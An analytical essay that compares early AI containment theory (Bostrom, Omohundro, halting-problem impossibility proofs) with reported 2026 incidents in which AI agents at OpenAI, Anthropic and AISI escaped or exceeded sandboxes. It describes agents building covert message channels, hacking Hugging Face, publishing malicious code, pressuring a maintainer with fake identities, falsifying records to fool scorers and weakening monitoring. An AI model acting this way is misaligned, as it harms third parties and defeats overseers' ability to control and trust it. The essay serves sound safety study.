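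Military engineers would certainly have thought of radio leaks, since governments had been shielding computers against them for decades. Bostrom added the idea of an AI that could discover and use such a leak without a human spy to plan the operation. He also argued that perfect isolation was practically impossible, because anyone who observes the system gets information from it. Lampson's billing channel was an earlier example of this problem.

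Bostrom also considered rewarding the AI for cooperating. In one scheme, the AI wants secret codes that its owners hand over one at a time, and almost all of its remaining satisfaction depends on the next code. If cheating carries at least a 2% risk of losing that code, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, an AI that maximises expected utility should cooperate. The scheme still relies on people, since an AI that didn't trust its owners to keep handing over codes might take precautions of its own, some of which could be dangerous.

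Human impatience was another weakness of containment. Bostrom suggested tripwires, which shut a project down if the AI tries to break out or its abilities grow suspiciously fast. He thought developers might undermine the tripwires if their work kept being stopped. Isolation also makes an AI less useful, so its owners have a reason to loosen the restrictions. The danger that people will weaken their own safeguards is perhaps the most practical of his warnings, because it doesn't require the AI to be especially clever.

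Some readers thought Bostrom underestimated people. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wanted more attention to simple ways of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who wrote that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and that people would change the programs if one did. Kelly's forecast is a useful alternative to Bostrom's because it implies that developers will notice bad behaviour in time and be able to correct it.

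Two papers connected this discussion to older security research. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI and advised never releasing an AI from its box. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, examined how to build such a box and how much securing it would reduce the AI's usefulness.

### The impossibility argument

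Even with a perfect box, people would still need to know when it is safe to let the AI out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no general procedure could determine this. The 2021 journal version narrowed the conclusion slightly, from "containment" to "total containment".

The argument rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If a perfect tester existed, somebody could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester would be wrong about that program, so no perfect tester can exist.

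Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. Let Harm(*R*, *D*) be a test that always finishes, and that answers "true" if running program *R* on input *D* would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. Now take any program *T* and input *I*, run in isolation so that *T* can't hurt anyone, and build a new program called HaltHarm:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
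2. When *T* has stopped, do something harmful.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* stops. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* stops on input *I*.

Anyone with the harm test could use it to find out whether any given program stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the harm test can't exist.

This covers programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such an AI could run any program, that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. Checking the AI would then be as hard as checking every possible program.

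The mathematics is sound but not very new. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar result for practically any question about what a program does, and *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to machine ethics. A press statement from one of the research institutes involved went further than the theorem. It was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, but the proof does not apply to many kinds of control.

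### What the proof leaves possible

Within weeks, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works on all programs, whereas developers need to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

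An example in the 2021 paper now illustrates this objection. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, on a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned that even for programs with five internal states, about 40 candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains impossible to solve. The winner was the program that had held the record since 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

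The theorem also concerns a perfect test, since the paper defines a control strategy as one that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious checker could reject any program that contains a harmful step. It would reject HaltHarm even when *T* runs forever and the harmful step never happens, but this false alarm does no damage. The analysts who searched for covert channels in the 1980s accepted false alarms too when they treated every failed proof as a possible leak. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, and that in the best case a checker's error rate would be very small but never zero.

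CSER's other suggestion was to design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such restrictions would make an AI useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They were at least partly right, because much of the value of today's AI agents comes from letting them write and run code.

Developers can confine code without predicting what it will do. The seL4 proof covered only the kernel, but it applied to any program running on top, and the gap that Spectre exposed in it was unrelated to the halting problem. Real sandboxes are also much more likely to fail because of a bug or a missing assumption than because of a limit on what can be computed.

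In the 1980s, Fred Cohen, who did some of the first academic research on computer viruses, proved an almost identical impossibility result for antivirus software. He showed that no program can detect every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. If the detector classifies it as a virus, the program doesn't spread, so the detector is wrong either way.

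Companies sold virus scanners despite Cohen's proof, and the scanners caught many viruses by recognising known ones and looking for suspicious behaviour. Customers tolerated some errors. When researchers got malware past one antivirus product by adding text from trusted software, they exploited an ordinary weakness in that product, which Cohen's proof would not have helped them find.

The comparison is only partly reassuring about AI. A scanner that misses one virus in a thousand is still useful, because most infections are survivable and its maker can update it afterwards. Alfonseca and colleagues worried about a system for which one mistake might be catastrophic, so even a small error rate could be too high. Whether it is depends on how much harm a mistake would do and what other safeguards exist, and computability theory can't measure either.

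### What later events could test

None of these writers gave a deadline. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a technology reporter, that AI with general human abilities might be a century or more away, and that if it never arrived, the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise". Even so, the works contain expectations specific enough to compare with real incidents:

- The system that escapes will be superintelligent, or at least capable of improving itself. An escape by a weaker system would mean that the danger began earlier than these writers assumed.
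- Its internal design will matter little. Omohundro expected neural networks, theorem provers and other designs to develop the same drives once they were powerful enough.
- It will get out by persuading or deceiving the person guarding it, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected.
- If it doesn't get out through a person, it will use a physical effect its designers overlooked, which was Bostrom's example, or break into other computers, which was Omohundro's.
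- It will break its limits because this helps with the task it already has. It won't need malice or a built-in wish for freedom.
- It will resist shutdown, copy itself and gather more resources than anyone meant it to have.
- The people in charge will want to keep it confined and will fail. Kelly's opposite expectation was that they would notice bad behaviour and correct it.
- Developers will weaken the confinement themselves, because an isolated AI is less useful and alarms slow their work.
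- Programs that check AI systems for danger will sometimes be wrong. The theorem guarantees this for a checker that has to judge every possible program, so what remains to be tested is how often checkers fail on the systems people actually build.

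## The AI sandbox escapes of 2026 compared with the theory

By 2026 AI companies were routinely running agents, built on language models, on which the containment theories could be fairly tested. The agents worked for hours or days on hard computing tasks, often in sandboxes without internet access. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that some of these agents had attacked real systems or gone beyond the limits of their tests.

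### From shared notes to Hugging Face

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal service and began leaving one another messages there, which made the service a storage channel. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents didn't need to break into anything to do this, because the company had given them all the same login.

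By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through the service. In June they gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests, but on 8 July agents set up a new message board and got back online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

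The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before. This may be partly because agents with hard tasks ran for longer and had more time to find the board.

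Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was growing did.

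The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, although early reports suggested that they wanted the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

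The numbers are more reliable than the account of motives. Many of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

In another case at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent in training got past its sandbox's network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off after about 12 minutes, but the training run, which was expected to stop automatically, kept going. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

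### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents involving six runs. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had left the environment online, so Claude got out without defeating any barrier.

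Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This isn't the chance that Claude will misbehave once it is online, because the total includes runs in which the sandbox worked properly and Claude had no opportunity to do so.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

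Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it later signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. Good evidence supports the operational part. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website from Irregular's environment for the same reason. These findings do not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

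AISI's case differed from the others because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

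In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's sandbox.

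### Expectations that came true

The evidence best supports Omohundro's expectation that a system would break its limits because doing so helped with the task it already had. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the exercise, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

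The agents also sought resources. OpenAI's agents gained logins, administrator accounts and the use of other people's computers, and Mythos 5 tried to get money to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an account. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the US security think tank IST, classifies all three organisations' cases as unauthorised resource acquisition. Most of these resources had an immediate use, so they are weak evidence of a general drive to accumulate resources. The better evidence is that some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access that might be useful to the group later.

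Omohundro was also right that an AI would break into other computers, and Bostrom was right that developers would loosen the confinement themselves. OpenAI's package service had an internet connection because agents needed software, and all three organisations had switched off some safeguards. Bostrom expected impatience to be the cause, but much of the reason in these cases was that developers can't measure what a model is able to do if they test it with the usual safeguards on.

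Omohundro's argument therefore gets the top grade, "use in the wild", with a lead time of about 19 years. It deserves less credit than the grade and lead time suggest, because he named no particular target and gave no deadline.

Lampson's 1973 note matches the mechanism more closely. OpenAI's package service violated his rules for confined programs, because it gave the agents a shared memory and had its own route to the internet. Lampson anticipated this weakness but not the whole incident, because he was worried about a person planting a program to steal data, and nobody had planted these agents to signal to one another.

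### Expectations that failed or remain untested

None of the agents was superintelligent, so the danger began with weaker systems than the early writers had assumed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. The agents also spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

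The agents also got online without persuading anyone to let them out, either through software or because the connection was already open. Mythos 5 did pressure a human, but it was already online, and the person was a stranger who refused. The closest parallel to the AI-box game was between two of OpenAI's agents. One had paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

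None of the agents in the 2026 escapes used an exotic physical channel, such as the radio signals Bostrom imagined. They had easier routes, so the absence of such channels doesn't refute him.

Omohundro's claim that an AI's internal design would matter little is hard to test, since every agent was built on a large language model. Training and instructions clearly mattered, however. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began because it had trained models to cooperate on other tasks. In a later test, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument, since he allowed that designers could counteract the drives, but it suggests the drives are easier to weaken than he implied.

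The escapes showed little sign of the self-preservation Omohundro predicted. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out of a test. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that did almost the opposite of what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. They risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, and in some cases crashed or ended their own runs. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little working time left and pressing them to volunteer.

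Kelly's forecast that people would notice and correct bad behaviour was partly right. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it. OpenAI also stopped its agents, but only after an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. Staff had noticed a warning in late May but had not understood it.

The impossibility theorem had no bearing on any of this. OpenAI had programs that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

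### A crowd of agents

Early writers on containment mostly imagined one very capable AI in one box. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents of more ordinary ability found one another and divided up the work. Some looked for flaws, some searched for logins, and others coordinated. One agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the others from moving private data.

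AISI saw a smaller version of this. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login that a different company's agent had left exposed, so the agents didn't need to have the same developer.

The containment theories described earlier did not cover such a group, but other computer security research did. The covert-channel researchers of the 1970s and 1980s assumed that two programs on a shared machine might cooperate in secret. A developer who had applied their methods to OpenAI's sandboxes would have asked what one agent could change that another could read, and the package service would have been an obvious answer.

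The other surprise was how carelessly the tests were set up. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to attack in the required way. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Flawed tests can't be the full explanation, because AISI's agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. IST also points out that in every incident, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet.

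### Vindication or ordinary carelessness

Many commentators saw the Hugging Face attack as proof that the early theorists had been right. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, wrote that the attack was "exactly what doomers predicted" and that it made their other predictions, such as AIs copying themselves across the internet, more likely.

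Others blamed bad engineering. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argued that the agents had done what the test was designed to make them do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Jason Keirstead, a technology executive, told The Stack that the agents had no need for access to the package service. Lawfare objected that OpenAI had presented the story as one about powerful models rather than negligence or a badly configured sandbox.

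Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said the AI hadn't wanted to hack anything. He said people had built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the normal controls, and underestimated the model. Häggström replied in *Going rogue* that a goal adopted as a means to an end can be just as dangerous as a sinister final goal. Häggström is right about this. Buckley meant to correct alarming headlines, but his account closely resembles what Omohundro predicted. So does Justin Cappos's explanation in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise.

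Newport's argument fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic told Claude to break into a target, set no limits on where to look, and wrongly said that everything was offline. OpenAI told its agents to use one specific flaw. Their written reasoning shows that many knew Hugging Face was out of bounds, and a few refused to attack it, so the task didn't force the others to.

Ordinary security practice would probably have prevented much of the trouble. Checking the connection before each test would have avoided Anthropic's incidents, and giving each agent its own login and storage would have made OpenAI's first message board much harder to build. It is less clear whether ordinary practice would have prevented the later stages, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. A sandbox with no connected services would have closed that route, but the agents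 could then have installed only software that OpenAI had put there in advance.

These precautions were well known, and the companies had managed without them for years. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was normal and that what had changed was the models' abilities. The theory was useful in practice mainly because it gave developers a reason to tighten their sandboxes before that change. It helped them much less in deciding what to tighten, which they could have learned from security manuals.

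However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, developers will also need to change how agents behave when a task is impossible, which is the part of the problem Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about.

Pueyo's inference goes too far. The incidents support the claim that an AI will break rules to complete a task, which makes predictions that depend mainly on that claim somewhat more likely. The incidents provide little support for predictions that also require superhuman persuasion or an AI determined to survive.

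### An AI's scoring of the early writings

In August 2026 a participant in the early debates published a more direct attempt to score them. He had asked Anthropic's Claude how prescient four pre-2015 documents now looked and which of their claims were most clearly wrong. Claude judged that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky had described the problem mostly correctly but were mostly wrong about the technology. It found that some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, although in AI systems unlike those he expected. Of the five people in a 2013 conversation, it rated Yudkowsky both the most prescient and the most mistaken.

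These verdicts are plausible, and the first two agree fairly well with the comparison above, but they are weak evidence. Claude, an AI, wrote the assessments and nobody vetted them, as the person who published them acknowledged. Claude also had information about how events turned out, and asking how prescient a document seems encourages counting loose matches as correct predictions.

### Hiding from overseers

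Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well and conceal its real aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

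In the observed cases, the agents altered records to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. This aim was much narrower than the one Bostrom feared, but human investigators later had to rely on the same records.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves overseers less to check.

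## Why some warnings were acted on and others were not

How soon a defence follows a warning depends on the people who receive it as well as on the attack. In *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, Elovici and Rokach (2014) measured how quickly researchers and companies respond to known attacks. They chose five threats with distinctive names: phishing, SQL injection, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), distributed denial of service (flooding a service with traffic from many computers) and advanced persistent threats (long, well-funded intrusions against a chosen target).

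Researchers looked up the year each threat was first reported. They then searched eleven databases for the first scientific paper and the first patent application to mention that threat.

| Threat | First report | First scientific paper | First patent application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1987 | 1988 | 2004 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | 2004 |
| Botnets | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 |
| Distributed denial of service | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
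| Advanced persistent threats | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 |

Researchers usually took about a year to respond. Elovici and Rokach put the delay for patents at more than two years in their summary and one to six years in their text, but the dates in their table give 2 to 17 years, with a median of five. The 17-year figure, for phishing, is doubtful because the text dates the first incident to 1996. Elovici and Rokach treated a patent as a sign that a company was developing a product, and concluded that users may have no effective product for the first two or three years.

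This study can't show how often theory came first, because it measures from when a threat was named and would have missed an earlier paper that described the same attack in other words. All five threats became famous, so the sample contains no false alarms. Patents are also a rough measure of defence, since careful programmers could prevent SQL injection without buying anything.

Elovici and Rokach suspect that companies wait for evidence that customers will pay. They also mention an argument for waiting, which is that nobody can properly test a defence against an attack that doesn't exist yet.

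### The military market for secure computers

The US Defense Department required developers of its most secure computers to search for covert channels before any attack through one was publicly known. But its standard tolerated slow channels, and *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) argued that this tolerance had become a threat to classified information. On what the paper called a cynical interpretation, developers had come to treat security between clearance levels as an ideal to approach rather than a requirement to meet. Slowing a channel only delays the leak, since even one that carries a millionth of a bit per second can answer a yes-or-no question in about twelve days.

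Proctor and Neumann proposed removing the channels by changing how computers share resources. The disk quota leaks information because a Secret program can change how much space is left for everyone else. If each clearance level has a fixed share of the disk, filling one share reveals nothing to the other levels, though any space a level doesn't need is wasted. They did not think a processor could serve several levels both securely and practically, so they wanted each processor to handle a single level, with the levels sharing only disk drives and network connections designed to keep them apart.

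The US Air Force funded the work behind this proposal, but nobody built the system. Millen guesses that no sponsor wanted to give up the comforting cliché that it couldn't be done. There are also less cynical explanations. Buyers could already get computers that met the official standard, and the new design needed specialised hardware. Some buyers had little to fear from covert channels, for example because all their users were cleared for everything on the machine. Those who could accept no leak at all could keep a separate, unconnected computer for each security level. This was clumsy and often expensive, but it had no covert channels.

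The standard probably made developers look for a problem that most of them would otherwise have ignored, but gave them little reason to do more than it required.

### Why chip designers passed over a decade of papers

Researchers published attacks through caches and branch predictors for more than a decade before Spectre, so processor designers had plenty of public warning. But the tools designers used to verify a chip checked whether it gave the right answer, but not how long it took, so a chip could leak secrets through timing and still pass every test.

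In March 2018, two months after the announcement of Spectre and Meltdown, 54 people from universities, industry and government met to discuss information leaks of this kind. Their report, *NSF Workshop on Side and Covert Channels in Computing Systems* (Venkataramani, Schaumont and colleagues, 2019), describes a division of labour that made the problem easy to miss. Since the 1960s, manufacturers have published the list of instructions a processor can carry out, but they remain free to change how it does so. Designers can therefore add a faster cache without breaking anyone's programs, and programmers don't need to know it exists. Neither group was clearly responsible for what information the cache might leak.

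Architects also had good methods for measuring speed and power use, but no comparable way to measure leakage. According to Venkataramani and colleagues, security had long been an afterthought in computer design, and designers had learned to think of a computer as an isolated machine even as cloud customers began to share processors. The participants were mostly academics who recommended more funding and more places to publish for their own field, so they had some incentive to describe the neglect as serious. Still, their account is consistent with Intel's position that its vulnerable chips had worked to specification.

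The early papers also gave chip makers an excuse to do nothing. Most of the attacks stole keys from cryptographic software, so chip makers could leave the defence to its programmers, as an Intel architect did in 2005. That was defensible until Spectre, because constant-time code gave much less protection against it.

### OpenAI's missed chances

OpenAI's staff had far more specific warnings than the chip designers, because they could see the behaviour on their own systems. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to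 stop.

The next chance came on 5 July, after the agents had crashed the package service. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access. They blocked the route, withdrew the shared login, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests on 7 July. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, which agents soon replaced.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. The people who had investigated the June alert did know about the board. The July response addressed only the flaw and left the same kind of agents working on the same impossible tasks, which gave them a strong incentive to look for another flaw.

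OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour isn't clearly either a safety or a security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. It also concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June decision is easier to defend if many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the responders had already found agents communicating without authorisation, and they should have given that more weight than an unexplained alert.

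The company now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will interrupt some harmless experiments, but staff no longer have to understand a new kind of behaviour before stopping it. The rule also depends on equipment working, and the automatic stop failed in September.

### Why researchers study unlikely attacks

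Many papers describe attacks that nobody is likely to try, which gives people who receive warnings a good reason to be sceptical. Critics often blame research incentives, which may favour new, mathematically tidy attacks over crude ones that criminals would use.

The best evidence for this pattern comes from adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences had used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found none. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because the viewers won't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock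 the sign over.

These rules made it easy to score a defence and compare it with the previous one, which helped produce many follow-up papers. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the measure and was also one of the critics, had intended it as a toy problem whose solutions might carry over to harder ones, but they mostly didn't. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. When they altered only the background around each digit, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the picture also defeated it, after a median of six attempts.

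Herley and van Oorschot report a wider complaint that security researchers publish too many attacks and overemphasize them. They themselves argue that showing a side channel works doesn't establish whether everyone should defend against it or only some people in some circumstances. This helps explain how chip designers could disregard so many papers. Herley and van Oorschot also warn against "crypto-envy", the wish to make all security research as mathematical as cryptography.

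Neither paper measured what universities or journals reward, so incentives are a plausible but unproven explanation. Access to records of real attacks may matter just as much. Gilmer and colleagues praise an older spam study built around a trick spammers were using at the time, misspelling the words that filters looked for. Spam reaches everyone, but companies tend to keep records of other attacks private. A researcher without such records may choose a mathematical problem because it is the only one available.

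Unrealistic attacks can also be worth studying. Herley and van Oorschot distinguish papers that show how to exploit a mistake in one product from those that disprove a general belief. For example, researchers showed that attackers could assemble a malicious program from fragments of legitimate code already on a computer. Security experts had assumed that a computer was safe from malicious code if attackers couldn't insert their own. Goodfellow similarly defends work on tiny changes to images as basic research that may become useful for security later.

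### The case for acting early

A stronger reason to take unlikely attacks seriously is that they can become easier to carry out. Radios that do most of their signal processing in software were once an expensive military curiosity, but hobbyists now own them, which makes Tempest attacks easier. Similarly, OpenAI expects that many other AI models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

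Fixing a flaw late also tends to take more time and work, especially in hardware. After Spectre, Arm introduced new instructions to limit speculative execution. These were likely to take about four years to appear in chips, and it would probably be several more years before programmers had the tools and habits to use them.

Suppose that fixing a flaw costs $1 million while a chip is being designed and $20 million after it is on sale. Even ignoring the harm from attacks, the early repair saves money on average if the chance of eventually needing it is above

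1 / 20 = 5%.

A company that received 20 such warnings and acted on all of them would recover its costs if only one proved necessary. These figures are invented, but they show why a low success rate isn't enough reason to ignore warnings about hardware. The argument is much weaker when a late repair costs about the same as an early one. For example, a government can shield an ordinary office after finding evidence of eavesdropping, though it can't recover the secrets already lost.

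### Whether publication helps attackers

A published warning reaches attackers as well as defenders. Bilge and Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary of the study.

That figure is a maximum, and it counts attacks rather than the damage they did. Before disclosure, a few attackers could use the flaw against people who didn't know it existed. Afterwards, many more attackers tried it, but defenders could look for it and install a fix once there was one. Secrecy had not protected the earlier victims either, since the longest hidden attack lasted 30 months.

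Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data offers some support for publishing. For 366 flaws, they could tell whether evidence of a repair or evidence of exploitation appeared first, and in 307 cases (84%) it was the repair. Many attackers may therefore depend on people who are slow to update. This evidence is weak, because most of the exploitation dates again come from late catalogue listings.

In a first version of their measurements, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code. Anyone using those dates would have found that attacks started when the code was published, and might have wrongly concluded that publication caused them.

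The usual compromise is to warn the affected companies first and publish later. This gave chip makers seven months to prepare for Meltdown and Spectre. It works less well when nobody knows who is affected. After Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI, other developers building on language models had no public warning for about four months. Private warnings are also easy to ignore. Four chatbot companies, for example, didn't reply to Weiss and colleagues. I expect publication to do the most good when a fix is ready or when the people responsible have refused to make one.

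 In cases between those two, the balance is much harder to judge.

AI agents now read published research too. According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face got both their shortcut to ExploitGym's hidden codes and their mistaken belief about how the test was scored from its published paper and code.
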